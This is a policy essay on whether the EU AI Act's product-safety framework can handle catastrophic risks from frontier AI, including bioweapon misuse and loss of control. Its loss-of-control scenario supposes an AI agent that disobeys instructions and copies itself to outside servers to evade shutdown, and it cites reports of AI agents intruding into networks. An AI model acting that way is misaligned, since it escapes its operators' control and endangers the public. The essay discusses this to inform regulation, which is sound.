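# Does EU product-safety law fit catastrophic risks from frontier AI?

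## How a product-safety law came to cover frontier AI

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its purpose, set out in Article 1, is to improve the working of the EU's internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of the Act deals with AI systems designed for a particular use, such as ranking job applicants. One chapter, which lawmakers added during the negotiations, deals with general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own systems. "Frontier AI" usually refers to the most capable of these models.

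*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by the legal scholars Kaminski and Selbst, describes the Act as a product-safety law at its core, with later provisions on general-purpose AI that depart from that core.

### The New Legislative Framework in five steps

The EU's common system for product safety is the New Legislative Framework (NLF), which dates from 2008. One of its acts, Decision 768/2008, contains model provisions that lawmakers copy into laws on particular products, such as lifts and fireworks, so that these laws share the same concepts. The NLF itself has no rules for particular products. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* page lists thirty laws that follow the model provisions or build on them, including the law on toys and the AI Act.

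Take a battery-powered car that a small child can sit in and drive.

The law begins with *essential requirements*, which set out what a safe toy has to achieve. The Council of the EU's *Toy safety* page lists six kinds of hazard: physical and mechanical properties, electrical properties, flammability, chemicals, hygiene and radioactivity. For the toy car, a requirement might be that its top speed must not put the child at risk of injury, with no limit given in kilometres per hour. CEN, one of Europe's three official standards bodies, explains in *The 'New Approach'* that essential requirements define the results a maker must reach or the risks it must deal with, and leave the technical solution to the maker. The law therefore doesn't need to change each time the technology does.

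The figure comes from a *harmonised standard*. The Commission, the EU's executive, asks a body such as CEN to write one, and engineers at that body settle on a maximum speed and a way of measuring it. Makers don't have to follow the standard, but they have a strong reason to. Article 15 of the EU's new toy regulation, reproduced in EdLaw's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport*, provides that a toy which meets a published harmonised standard "shall be presumed" to meet the essential requirements that the standard covers. A maker who doesn't follow the standard has to show that the toy meets those requirements without the help of that presumption.

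The next step is *conformity assessment*, the check before sale. The maker of the toy car has to assess the hazards and document that the car meets the requirements. The maker can do this alone for some products, but others require an outside testing body, called a "notified body", which is usually a private organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.

The maker then puts the *CE marking* on the car and may sell it anywhere in the Union. The marking is the maker's own declaration that the car conforms, and no public authority has to check the car before it goes on sale. The new toy regulation will also replace the traditional declaration of conformity with a digital product passport accessed through a QR code. The regulation does not become fully applicable until 1 August 2030, according to Product Compliance Institute's *New EU Toy Safety Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 published*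 (2025).

The last step is *market surveillance*, in which national authorities inspect goods already on sale and can have dangerous ones withdrawn or recalled. The Council of the EU reports that toys were the second most notified products in the EU's rapid alert system in 2023. Many unsafe toys evidently pass or bypass the earlier steps, and the system copes because authorities can still remove them from sale.

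### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the proposal regulated AI systems as products, much as EU law already regulated toys. No single list of hazards would suit every AI system, because the term covers everything from spam filters to medical scanners. The Commission therefore sorted systems by *intended purpose*, meaning the use for which the provider says the system is meant. The provider is the company that develops a system and places it on the market under its own name.

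Kaminski and Selbst compare the AI Act to a traffic light. It forbids a short list of practices, applies detailed rules to a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and permits everything else while encouraging self-regulation. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, count four tiers, because some otherwise permitted systems must meet transparency requirements. Most of the Act deals with the high-risk tier.

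A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that is already covered by certain EU product laws and needs an outside assessment. If the toy car had a camera and software to brake before a staircase, and toy law required a third-party check of the car, that software would be high-risk. Or the system may serve one of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment or biometric identification. In both cases, the provider's stated purpose matters a great deal. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since made this more explicit. It ties a component's "safety function" to the purpose of preventing or reducing risks to health and safety, and its recitals add that the provider determines that purpose.

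High-risk AI systems go through much the same five steps as the car. The essential requirements address problems such as biased outputs, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and weak defences against attack. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, writes the standards. The provider carries out a conformity assessment, sometimes with a notified body, and applies the CE marking. Market surveillance authorities then take over.

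As Kaminski and Selbst explain, this approach assumes that one actor develops an AI system, another uses it, and both know what it is for. That describes a recruitment tool reasonably well. But a model that can both draft contracts and debug software has no particular purpose, so it has no obvious risk tier.

### How general-purpose models entered the text

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, on 6 December, the Council of the EU, in which the member states' ministers sit, adopted its negotiating position on the Act, according to the Council's *Timeline*. The Council's text included a short title on general-purpose AI. It would have extended some of the draft Act's requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems, and left the Commission to work out later how they should apply.

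By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The European Parliament had yet to settle its position, and it took a different course. The text it adopted on 14 June 2023 defined both general-purpose AI systems and "foundation models", which are trained on very large amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Gstrein and colleagues call this the first draft to take full account of the new technology. It would have required developers of foundation models to identify risks, test their models and document them, whatever the models' final use. A flaw in a model carries over to every product built on it, so it makes sense to look for flaws in the model itself. That argument holds for catastrophic flaws as well as minor ones, but the examples Gstrein and colleagues give are language bias and poor reliability, not mass-casualty weapons.

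The Council, the Parliament and the Commission negotiated through the autumn of 2023, and general-purpose AI was among the most contested subjects. Several member states, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, resisted the Parliament's approach, which also gave more weight to fundamental rights than the Commission's proposal had. After a session of about 36 hours, the negotiators reached a deal, which the Council dates to 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May.

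The final Act drops the phrase "foundation model" and refers only to general-purpose AI models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Chapter V sets out the duties of their providers, all of whom must document their models. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because those models carry what the Act calls "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale risk that comes with frontier capabilities.

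Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, call the outcome a "parallel regime" for models, alongside the original one for systems. They object to using training compute to decide which models it covers. Their paper comes from CERRE, a think tank, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project. That support is relevant to their objection, but their description of the structure is hard to dispute.

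### Two regimes, two timetables

In the Act as it now stands, the two regimes compare as follows.

| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the Act | Chapter III | Chapter V |
| What brings them under the rules | Intended purpose, or a safety role in a regulated product | Generality; for the stricter duties, capabilities at the frontier, with training compute as a proxy |
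| Who carries the main duties | The provider of the system, with some duties for those who use it | The provider of the model |
| Main duties | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training content; for models with systemic risk, also assessing and reducing that risk and reporting serious incidents |
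| How a provider shows compliance | Harmonised standards, conformity assessment, CE marking | For now mainly a voluntary Code of Practice; no CE marking |
| Main supervisor | National authorities, and in some cases the AI Office | The AI Office, a service of the European Commission |
| Duties apply from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 |

Chapter V thus leaves out much of the middle of the product-safety procedure. No notified body examines or certifies a frontier model before release. The Code of Practice also has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard, because the recitals of the 2026 Omnibus state that such codes do not give a presumption of conformity.

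But Chapter V's duties still depend on an event taken from product-safety law, *placing on the market*, which is when a provider first makes a model available in the Union. The scope clause covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. This cutoff makes sense for a toy car, since a prototype in the factory endangers no child, but it is less clear that it makes sense for a frontier model.

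Providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, its AI Office spent the year in between receiving information from providers of the most advanced models and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports.

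The rules on high-risk systems were generally due to apply from that same day in August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the recitals, this was because the standards and the national authorities were late. The product-safety procedure for AI has therefore stalled at the second of its five steps, because engineers have not yet supplied the figures that the law leaves out. Only the other regime, which resembles product-safety law less, is in operation today.

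### Two catastrophes

A *catastrophic risk* here means a risk of mass death or comparable harm from a single event or chain of events. AI could cause such harm in many ways, and two of them are good tests of the law because they differ so much.

*Misuse for weapons* means using an AI model to make, obtain or deliver a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that can kill on a mass scale. Suppose a small group with some laboratory training wants to release a contagious virus, but its attempts to grow the virus keep failing. The members describe each failure to a general-purpose model, which helps them find the mistake, and eventually they succeed. The model has worked as it does for an honest biology student, and the harm came from its users' intentions.

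*Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Suppose a company puts an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) in charge of part of a power grid. The agent starts to act against its instructions and engineers switch it off, but it has already copied itself to servers elsewhere, and the copies still control that part of the grid. If hospitals and water pumps go without power for long enough, many people die, though nobody intended any harm.

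Nothing on that scale has happened, but smaller events have begun to make the second story less remote. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes the Digital SME Alliance, a European trade association, on what it called "the first autonomous intrusion on record", which came days before the Commission gained its power to fine model providers. An intrusion into a computer network is far less serious than a catastrophe, and the owners of a system that breaks into one may still be able to switch it off. But the intrusion shows that an AI system can harm outsiders without anyone having told it to.

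The Act covers both dangers, at least in name. When enforcement began, the Commission said that providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. But the Act's rules for dealing with these risks come from a system for goods like the toy car, which has a known use, a date of first sale and an owner who can send it back. The question is which parts of that system fit a home-made virus or an AI agent that will not stop.

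## What product-safety law assumes about hazards

The steps that bring a toy car to market make sense only if certain things are true of toy cars. EU law doesn't list these assumptions anywhere, but the procedure rests on something like the following premises:

1. The product has a stated purpose.
2. Someone can list its hazards and test for them before sale.
3. Standards record a settled state of the art in making such products safe.
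4. Some risk remains after all this, and that is tolerable.
5. Errors show up as incidents, and withdrawal or recall corrects them.

These assumptions are roughly true of toy cars. They all fit frontier models poorly, some worse than others, and the two catastrophes sometimes conflict with different assumptions.

### Purpose and foreseeable misuse

The provider states a system's intended purpose in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, a paper for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) point out that this statement is of little use for a general-purpose model. OpenAI created GPT-4 just to predict the next word in a text, and people then used it for a very wide range of tasks. The usual methods of risk management need a specific use, because without one the assessor doesn't know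 which failures matter. A system has to meet different requirements when it gives medical advice than when it runs job interviews.

A 2024 article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, defends the Act's use of product-safety law against most of its critics. But the article, whose author writes as a participant in the negotiations, calls the emphasis on intended purpose a major flaw that comes from product-safety law. Hardly any system has a single narrow use, and a provider can easily claim that its system's purpose isn't on the Act's list.

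Product-safety law requires makers to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as well as intended use. This means use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A child will stand on the seat of the toy car whatever the leaflet says, so the maker has to consider falls. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann traces the concept to product-safety laws such as those on machinery. His example for AI is a busy doctor who relies too heavily on a diagnostic tool. The provider should address that through design, limits on use, or at least a warning.

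Foreseeable misuse can include attempts to build weapons. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, notes that such misuse can be intentional. A group building a biological weapon misuses a model intentionally when it asks why its virus won't grow, and no frontier company could now call that unforeseeable. But the company may still be unable to tell which requests come from such groups, since an honest biology student may send the same ones. A warning might help a doctor who means no harm, but it is useless against people who intend to cause it.

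Loss of control fits the concept badly because the definition assumes that someone is using the system. When the agent in the power grid copies itself to outside servers, nobody is using it for that, rightly or wrongly. The provider can treat the event as a malfunction, which product-safety law covers. How well the law fits then depends on whether someone could have found the fault before release.

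### Listing hazards and testing for them

Pouget and Zuhdi describe how established industries assess and reduce product risks. The manufacturer lists the hazards, rates each for severity and likelihood, and plots them on a grid, typically three by three or five by five. A hazard's position on the grid shows whether the manufacturer may accept the risk or must reduce it. The manufacturer reduces risks first through safe design, then through guards and other protective measures, and finally by giving users information.

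The method works best on products whose components engineers can check one by one and then in combination, such as engines and ordinary computer programs. Pouget and Zuhdi liken most machine-learning systems to the human body, because nobody designed the systems' inner workings by hand. Developers therefore find out how such a system behaves mainly by trying it. An international software-safety standard recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems, because engineers can't verify AI piece by piece as they can other software.

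Regulators have been able to assess AI products when the AI was narrow. By March 2020, Europe had 240 AI-based medical devices with the CE marking, over half of them for radiology, although no standard covered AI in such devices. Regulators understood the data, inputs and outputs well enough to judge the devices.

Testers have no such boundaries with a frontier model. They can try only a tiny part of what users might type, and similar inputs can produce very different outputs. They also cannot test directly for either of the two catastrophes. An inspector can push a toy car down a staircase, but testers cannot let someone start an epidemic to see whether a model helps. They have to use substitutes, such as questions about virology, and infer the rest. Tests for loss of control have to take place where the agent cannot do serious damage, and it might behave differently where it can.

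Testing is still useful. If a model explains in a test how to get past the hard step in growing a dangerous virus, the company learns that the model can give dangerous help. The company learns much less if the model doesn't explain it, because a more skilful user might have got the answer out of it.

### What counts as the state of the art

The law measures a maker's safeguards against the "state of the art". According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the Commission has said that this means established and proven techniques, not experimental ones. Teichmann stresses that the benchmark changes. Once a better safeguard becomes accepted practice, providers are expected to adopt it, so the risk they are allowed to leave in place should shrink over time.

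That rule is sensible where proven techniques exist. In early 2024, Pouget and Zuhdi doubted that they existed for general-purpose models. The safety policies that leading companies had submitted to an international summit in the UK showed no consensus on the right approach. Practice has changed since then, notably because of the Code of Practice. But a duty to use proven techniques still demands very little if none exists for a particular hazard.

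Teichmann gives the example of an AI system that balances the load on an electricity grid, where a very rare condition could still cause an outage that nobody knows how to prevent. The provider might argue that it has reduced the risk as far as current technology allows, and that the remaining risk is acceptable until a solution appears. That argument is reasonable for an outage but terrible for a home-made virus, because it would let the provider go ahead on the grounds that nobody knows how to prevent the harm.

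### How much risk reduction is enough

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For high-risk AI systems, Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and then to judge whether the residual risk is "acceptable", which the Act does not define with a figure.

Before the AI Act was final, lawyers were already arguing over how far providers should have to reduce risk. The Commission's draft called for reducing it "as far as possible". Read strictly, this would require a provider to take every possible measure at any cost, and there is nearly always another test to run. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, consider the criterion unworkable if read narrowly. They prefer the Parliament's proposal at the time, which was based on what was reasonable.

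Teichmann reads a limit of reasonableness into the final wording, "technically feasible", though it still sounds strict. The limit comes from a safety-engineering principle called "as low as reasonably practicable", which sorts risks into three bands. Some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, and some are too small to require action. A maker may run a risk in the middle band only after reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Teichmann places high-risk AI in the middle band.

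He also writes that a provider should not deploy a system if its risk stays unacceptable even with state-of-the-art measures. That is hard to reconcile with the argument about the electricity grid. "Acceptable" could set a limit on risk, which a product can exceed even when its maker has done everything possible, or it could mean roughly "the best anyone can do at present". The two readings seldom conflict for toys, because makers know how to build safe ones, but they could give opposite answers on whether a company may release a frontier model.

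The draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but CEN-CENELEC state in its opening pages that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The company that wants to sell the system therefore decides how much risk is acceptable. A toymaker has the same freedom, but it soon learns from reports of injured children if it has accepted too much risk. The maker of a product that fails once in a thousand years would get no such warning.

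### Two hazards with the same expected deaths

*Withdrawal* stops further sales of a product, and *recall* brings back the copies already sold. Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider who learns that its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Authorities can also order these steps. Kaminski and Selbst observe that relying on recalls implies that harm is acceptable up to a point. Regulators learn what to fix from the first injuries, which works well as long as those injuries are few.

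An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows where this breaks down. Hazard A kills one person a year on average. Hazard B has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. The expected deaths are the same:

- A: 1 death a year
- B: 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 death a year

If A's deaths occur independently of each other, the chance that the regulator sees none of them in ten years is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. It will probably see around ten. The chance that it sees B in the same period is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰, or about 1 in 100,000. It would have to wait nearly 700,000 years for an even chance of seeing B once.

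So the regulator learns almost nothing about B from experience. If the estimate was badly wrong and B's true yearly chance is one in a thousand, B causes a thousand expected deaths a year, yet ten years without a disaster would still be 99% likely. If the regulator had made the same mistake about A, almost three people would have died each day, and it would have noticed within a week. The regulator also could not tell whether a safeguard against B worked, because there would almost certainly be no deaths to record with or without it.

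The grid of severity and likelihood can hide the problem. In Pouget and Zuhdi's example, the highest level of severity is serious injury, permanent impairment or death. Hazard B therefore gets the same rating as a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, and hazard A gets a worse rating than either. A careful maker would use a finer scale, or numbers. That works for B, whose probability is given, but nobody has such a number for a frontier model. If an estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the comparison of costs and benefits is wrong by the same factor.

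A and B need different methods even though their expected deaths are equal, because trial and error will bring A under control but will do nothing about B until it is too late. Equal expected deaths may justify equal spending on each hazard, although many people would give extra weight to a million deaths at once, because a society might not recover from them.

A better objection is that regulators can learn from the smaller incidents that come before disasters. This objection is strongest for loss of control, where AI agents have already broken into outside networks without causing a catastrophe. It is weaker for weapons, because a group that tries and fails to grow a virus has every reason to hide the attempt. In both cases the lessons may become outdated quickly, because the next model may be able to do things the last one could not.

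Recall would also come too late for much of the harm. Withdrawing a model that helped to make a virus wouldn't stop the virus from spreading. A company can recall an agent only if it knows where all the copies are, and it can't recall a model it has released for anyone to download.

### The gap in standards

An EU specification for a well-understood product can be very precise. Pouget and Zuhdi cite the Commission's specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. It sets the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople should carry out the test, what they must record, and the thresholds for a pass. They found AI standards "incomplete and immature" by comparison. A study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre examined eight promising AI standards and rated them all middling or poor for maturity and detail. Standards usually take about three years to write and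 often more than five to update, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

The European standards bodies have since made some progress, but slowly. The European Commission asked them in May 2023 for standards to support the Act, and its *General FAQ* lists ten areas, from data quality to cybersecurity. The deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a timeline published by the Council of the EU. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to let an AI standard skip its final vote if the preceding consultation, called the enquiry, goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure".

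The first standard, published in July 2026, covers quality management, or how a company organises, controls and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a fundamental step towards compliance. A company does need such procedures, but they don't specify how safe a system has to be. The standard also gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

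Most of the rest is still in draft. A sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards and 35 under development in the joint AI committee, and the one on risk management is among the 35. Catalogue entries give publication dates of January 2027 for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, and 30 May 2027 for its *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The later date is about six months before the first of the postponed high-risk duties applies.

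The standards now in preparation concern high-risk systems, according to the European Commission, so frontier models don't depend on them. Further delay therefore hurts makers of recruitment tools more than makers of frontier models, who wouldn't learn how to prevent a catastrophe from these standards even if they arrived on time.

### Boilers, medical devices and the case for the framework

The NLF's model is used for serious hazards as well as minor ones. Besides toys, it underlies EU law on medical devices and on pressure equipment such as boilers, both of which can kill when they fail. For the more dangerous kinds, manufacturers must involve outside testing bodies. Safety engineers also match their precautions to the risk. The main international standard on the safety of electronic systems has four levels, and the required measures become stricter as the risk from a failure grows.

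Its defenders also point to flexibility. The IAPP article argues that detailed rules would soon have become obsolete, whereas broad requirements leave the detail to standards and guidelines. The Commission can also update most of the Act's annexes, and the threshold for models with systemic risk, without a new law. It cannot change the definitions or prohibitions this way, because EU law reserves such essential elements for the legislature.

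Pressure equipment suggests a reply to the rare-event example, because engineers can assess the risk of a boiler exploding without waiting for one to explode. They know how steel fails, they can test a vessel by filling it with water and pumping it well above its working pressure, and they can estimate the chance of a rare failure from the known failure rates of the parts. Product-safety law can therefore deal with a hazard that no regulator has ever seen, if somebody understands the product.

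The reply works for boilers, and it would work for frontier models if anyone understood them as well. At present nobody can calculate the chance that an agent will escape its operators' control, because it has no parts whose failure rates could be used in the calculation. Flexible standards don't solve this problem, since the people who update them need to know what to write. The damage from a boiler explosion is also limited. If the engineers have made a mistake, the explosion damages one building and the authorities can recall the other boilers, whereas a contagious virus can spread worldwide from a single release.

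### What Chapter V drops and what it keeps

Kaminski and Selbst describe the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models as a departure from product safety because of how they were drafted. The drafters inserted them into the existing bill instead of rewriting it, and the provisions imitate some of the bill's concepts but use different institutions and means of enforcement. The AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises the models because the drafters treated them as inherently transnational. Kaminski and Selbst find it odd that the Act still gives general-purpose models that follow a standard a presumption of conformity, since it never requires those models to undergo conformity assessment.

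Chapter V drops the assumption that a product has a stated purpose, so a provider can't avoid its duties by describing the model as a writing aid. This removes the worst mismatch between product-safety law and frontier AI.

Chapter V of the AI Act still assumes, though more loosely, that someone can list the hazards and test for them. Providers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. But Chapter V drops the private testing body and does not replace it with a public one. By contrast, a public authority assesses a new medicine before allowing its sale.

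Under the AI Act, a settled state of the art is still mostly an expectation. Article 55 requires evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art, and it lets providers rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists. A provider who follows neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

Chapter V is also based on the premise that some risk is tolerable. It requires providers to mitigate systemic risk but doesn't specify how much may remain, and the Code leaves companies to define their own risk tiers.

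Under Chapter V, providers must still report incidents, and the Commission can require recalls. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself before anything has gone wrong, which is an improvement for hazards like B. But a provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Kaminski and Selbst remark that risk regulation often starts from the idea that a technology must be fixed so that people can use it, and Chapter V starts from the same idea.

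## Fundamental rights as the measure of harm

Like a toymaker, the provider of a high-risk AI system has to prevent injuries, but it must also protect people's fundamental rights, which can be harmed without anyone being injured. For example, the AI Act is meant to prevent recruitment tools from rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity. Chapter V extends this concern to general-purpose models, because large-scale effects on fundamental rights can count as systemic risk.

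### Interference and proportionality

The rights come from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has the same legal rank as the EU's treaties. The Charter protects many rights, including those to life, private life, personal data protection, free expression and equal treatment. Most belong to individuals, though companies also hold some, such as the freedom to conduct a business.

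A lawyer applying the Charter first asks whether somebody has *interfered* with a right, meaning limited it in some way. Interference is often lawful, but it must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, and be *proportionate*, meaning suitable for a legitimate aim, no more intrusive than necessary, and no more burdensome than the aim justifies. The Act's rule on emotion recognition follows this logic. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) explain in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act prohibits AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical and safety reasons. The worker loses as much privacy either way, but the exception requires a better reason for the intrusion.

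Kaminski and Selbst point out that a case under EU law normally depends on whether someone has violated a right, rather than on how much measurable harm followed. This analysis doesn't require a count of victims, so one person's claim can be enough, even for a loss that a product-safety inspector would hardly notice. In *Bindl v Commission*, for example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to one person whose data it had unlawfully sent outside the Union.

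### Rights in a risk formula

The Act nevertheless defines risk as engineers do, by combining the probability of harm with its severity. Some legal scholars think it is contradictory to measure harm to a right this way. The Commission concluded in 2021 that it could not put a monetary value on the Act's effects on fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues are more hopeful, because judges already compare how serious interferences are when they apply the proportionality test, so an assessor can rank harms to rights without putting a price on them.

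Probability is harder to assess because it depends on which event the assessor is measuring. Suppose one chatbot conversation in a billion gives a would-be attacker decisive help, and people hold ten billion conversations a year. The provider could truthfully report either a risk of one in a billion per conversation or about ten such cases a year.

Risk is even harder to estimate for events that have never happened, such as the use of AI to create a bioweapon, an example given by Gasiola and colleagues. A provider who estimates probability only from past frequency will get zero, and so will calculate zero risk however many people the event could kill. That provider also has a reason to collect less data, since it can't count incidents it doesn't look for. Someone using Bayesian methods would start from a prior estimate and get a probability above zero, but would have to defend that prior.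 The paper calls the self-serving choice of a method "risk hacking" and recommends requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

It also argues that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the regulator considers how bad a harm would be before asking how likely it is. Some of the Act's prohibitions apply whatever the probability of harm. The list of high-risk uses also starts from serious effects, and a provider can then argue that its system poses no significant risk. This is a better starting point for catastrophes than multiplying severity by probability, because it stops the regulator from dismissing an enormous harm at the outset for being very unlikely.

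Severity-first reasoning helps a regulator decide which risks to examine, but it isn't enough to decide what to allow. Every car can kill someone, and no interference with one person's rights is more severe than death. The regulator still needs some idea of probability to explain why it permits cars and restricts a frontier model, and nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of loss of control.

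### Two legal traditions in one law

The best-known account of the tension between fundamental rights and product safety is *The EU AI Act* (Almada and Petit, 2025). The paper describes the Act as a hybrid of these two traditions of EU law and warns that the combination can fail if the structural differences between them are ignored. An earlier version compared the Act to a medley that tries to combine the best of both traditions but may deliver too little of either.

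Engineers check a type of toy car before sale and accept that a few children may still get hurt. In a rights case such as *Bindl*, a judge hears one person's complaint, usually after the event, and doesn't dismiss it just because millions of other people were treated properly. Almada and Petit examine the combination of product safety and fundamental rights through three themes from the study of law and technology.

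The *pacing problem* is that technology changes faster than law, as lawmakers found when ChatGPT appeared during their work on the Act. Product-safety law copes with change by leaving details to standards, while rights law relies on broad wording that judges apply to new facts. For example, the right to private life covers facial recognition even though the Charter doesn't mention it. But judges can apply rights this way only when someone brings a case, and Kaminski and Selbst note that the Act gives individuals no general right to sue a provider or the authority that supervises it. They contrast this with EU data protection law, under which people can do both and their cases can eventually reach the EU's highest court. Standard-writers may therefore wait a long time for judges to rule on what rights require of AI.

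The *regulatory lens* is the way lawmakers frame a technology, which affects the problems they notice and the tools they choose. In an earlier version of their work, Almada and Petit called this theme "a mismatch between means and ends". Kaminski and Selbst object that many AI systems work less like products than like bureaucracies, making decisions about people. Systems that raise safety concerns often need an outside assessment, whereas providers mostly certify for themselves that their systems respect rights. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) observe in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that nobody had used the CE marking to attest a product's compliance with fundamental rights before the Act. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the Act's most forceful obligations are those "you can audit", such as technical documentation and quality systems.

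Both the product-safety and the fundamental-rights framing of AI can miss a catastrophe. A model that helps a group grow a virus may have no defect for a safety engineer to find, and a rights lawyer will find no one whose rights have been limited until the virus is released.

*Institutional path dependence* means that institutions tend to keep working as they always have, even when lawmakers give them a new task. In the national plans that Kaminski and Selbst cite, Finland chose its transport and communications agency as its main contact point for the Act, and Italy its cybersecurity agency. Neither is an obvious place to find experts on discrimination. Luxembourg and Malta chose their data protection authorities, which at least deal with rights every day. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) finds that the bodies that write the standards seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy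 to interpret fundamental rights.

This concern is weaker for frontier models, because the AI Office is new and has no history of inspecting products such as toys. But the office is part of the Commission, which Kaminski and Selbst say is not a human-rights body. The EU's highest court has twice struck down Commission arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they violated fundamental rights. The same court can hear challenges to how the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so judges have a clearer route to reviewing Chapter V than to reviewing most of the Act.

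Almada and Petit's warning seems right for recruitment tools, where the provider follows a safety procedure but the harm is discrimination. Catastrophes are a different case because they are both safety failures and violations of rights.

### Mass death as a violation of rights

Article 2 of the Charter gives everyone the right to life, so mass death clearly falls within the Act's concern for fundamental rights, whether the cause is a virus or a failing power grid. Article 6 adds a right to "liberty and security", but judges have read it mainly as protection against arbitrary detention, so the right to life is the main basis for covering catastrophic harm.

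That right also requires public authorities to protect people before anyone dies. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people who lived beside it. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier, but the authorities had not fixed the problem. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. That court is not an EU institution, but the Charter gives the right to life the same meaning as the convention the court applies. Public authorities in the EU therefore can't wait for the first disaster if they know, or should know, that an activity seriously threatens life.

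This is an advantage over trial and error, although the ruling came eleven years after the explosion. The duty also falls on public authorities and not directly on companies. It is a strong reason to regulate frontier models, but lawmakers can learn little from it about which safeguards to require.

The rights framing has more trouble with small chances of enormous harm. Take hazard B from the earlier example, with its one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a million people. If all the victims live in the EU, which has about 450 million inhabitants, the risk to each inhabitant is:

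1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000/450,000,000 = 1 in 450 million a year

Even if the true chance of the disaster is a thousand times higher, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is only about 2 in a million, compared with about 44 in a million for dying on the EU's roads. A lawyer who assesses B one person at a time would therefore find that no individual has much of a complaint, even though the Union would face a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of losing a million people.

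A defender of the rights framing can reply that lawyers can consider a whole group of people at once. The Turkish authorities had a duty to everyone living near the tip, and nobody had to predict which of them would die. Judges also accept public security as a legitimate reason for limiting a company's freedom to do business, so they can weigh the danger to the whole population against the burden on one provider.

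The reply is strong where the danger is well understood. In Istanbul, the experts knew that rotting waste produces methane and that methane explodes. With loss of control over AI, experts disagree about how likely it is, while the provider can show exactly what a six-month delay would cost. The provider can also argue that a milder safeguard would be enough, since a proportionate measure must go no further than necessary. EU law addresses the uncertainty through the *precautionary principle*, which allows preventive measures while the science is uncertain. But that principle developed in environmental and health law, so the rights framing's best tool for uncertain catastrophes comes from another field.

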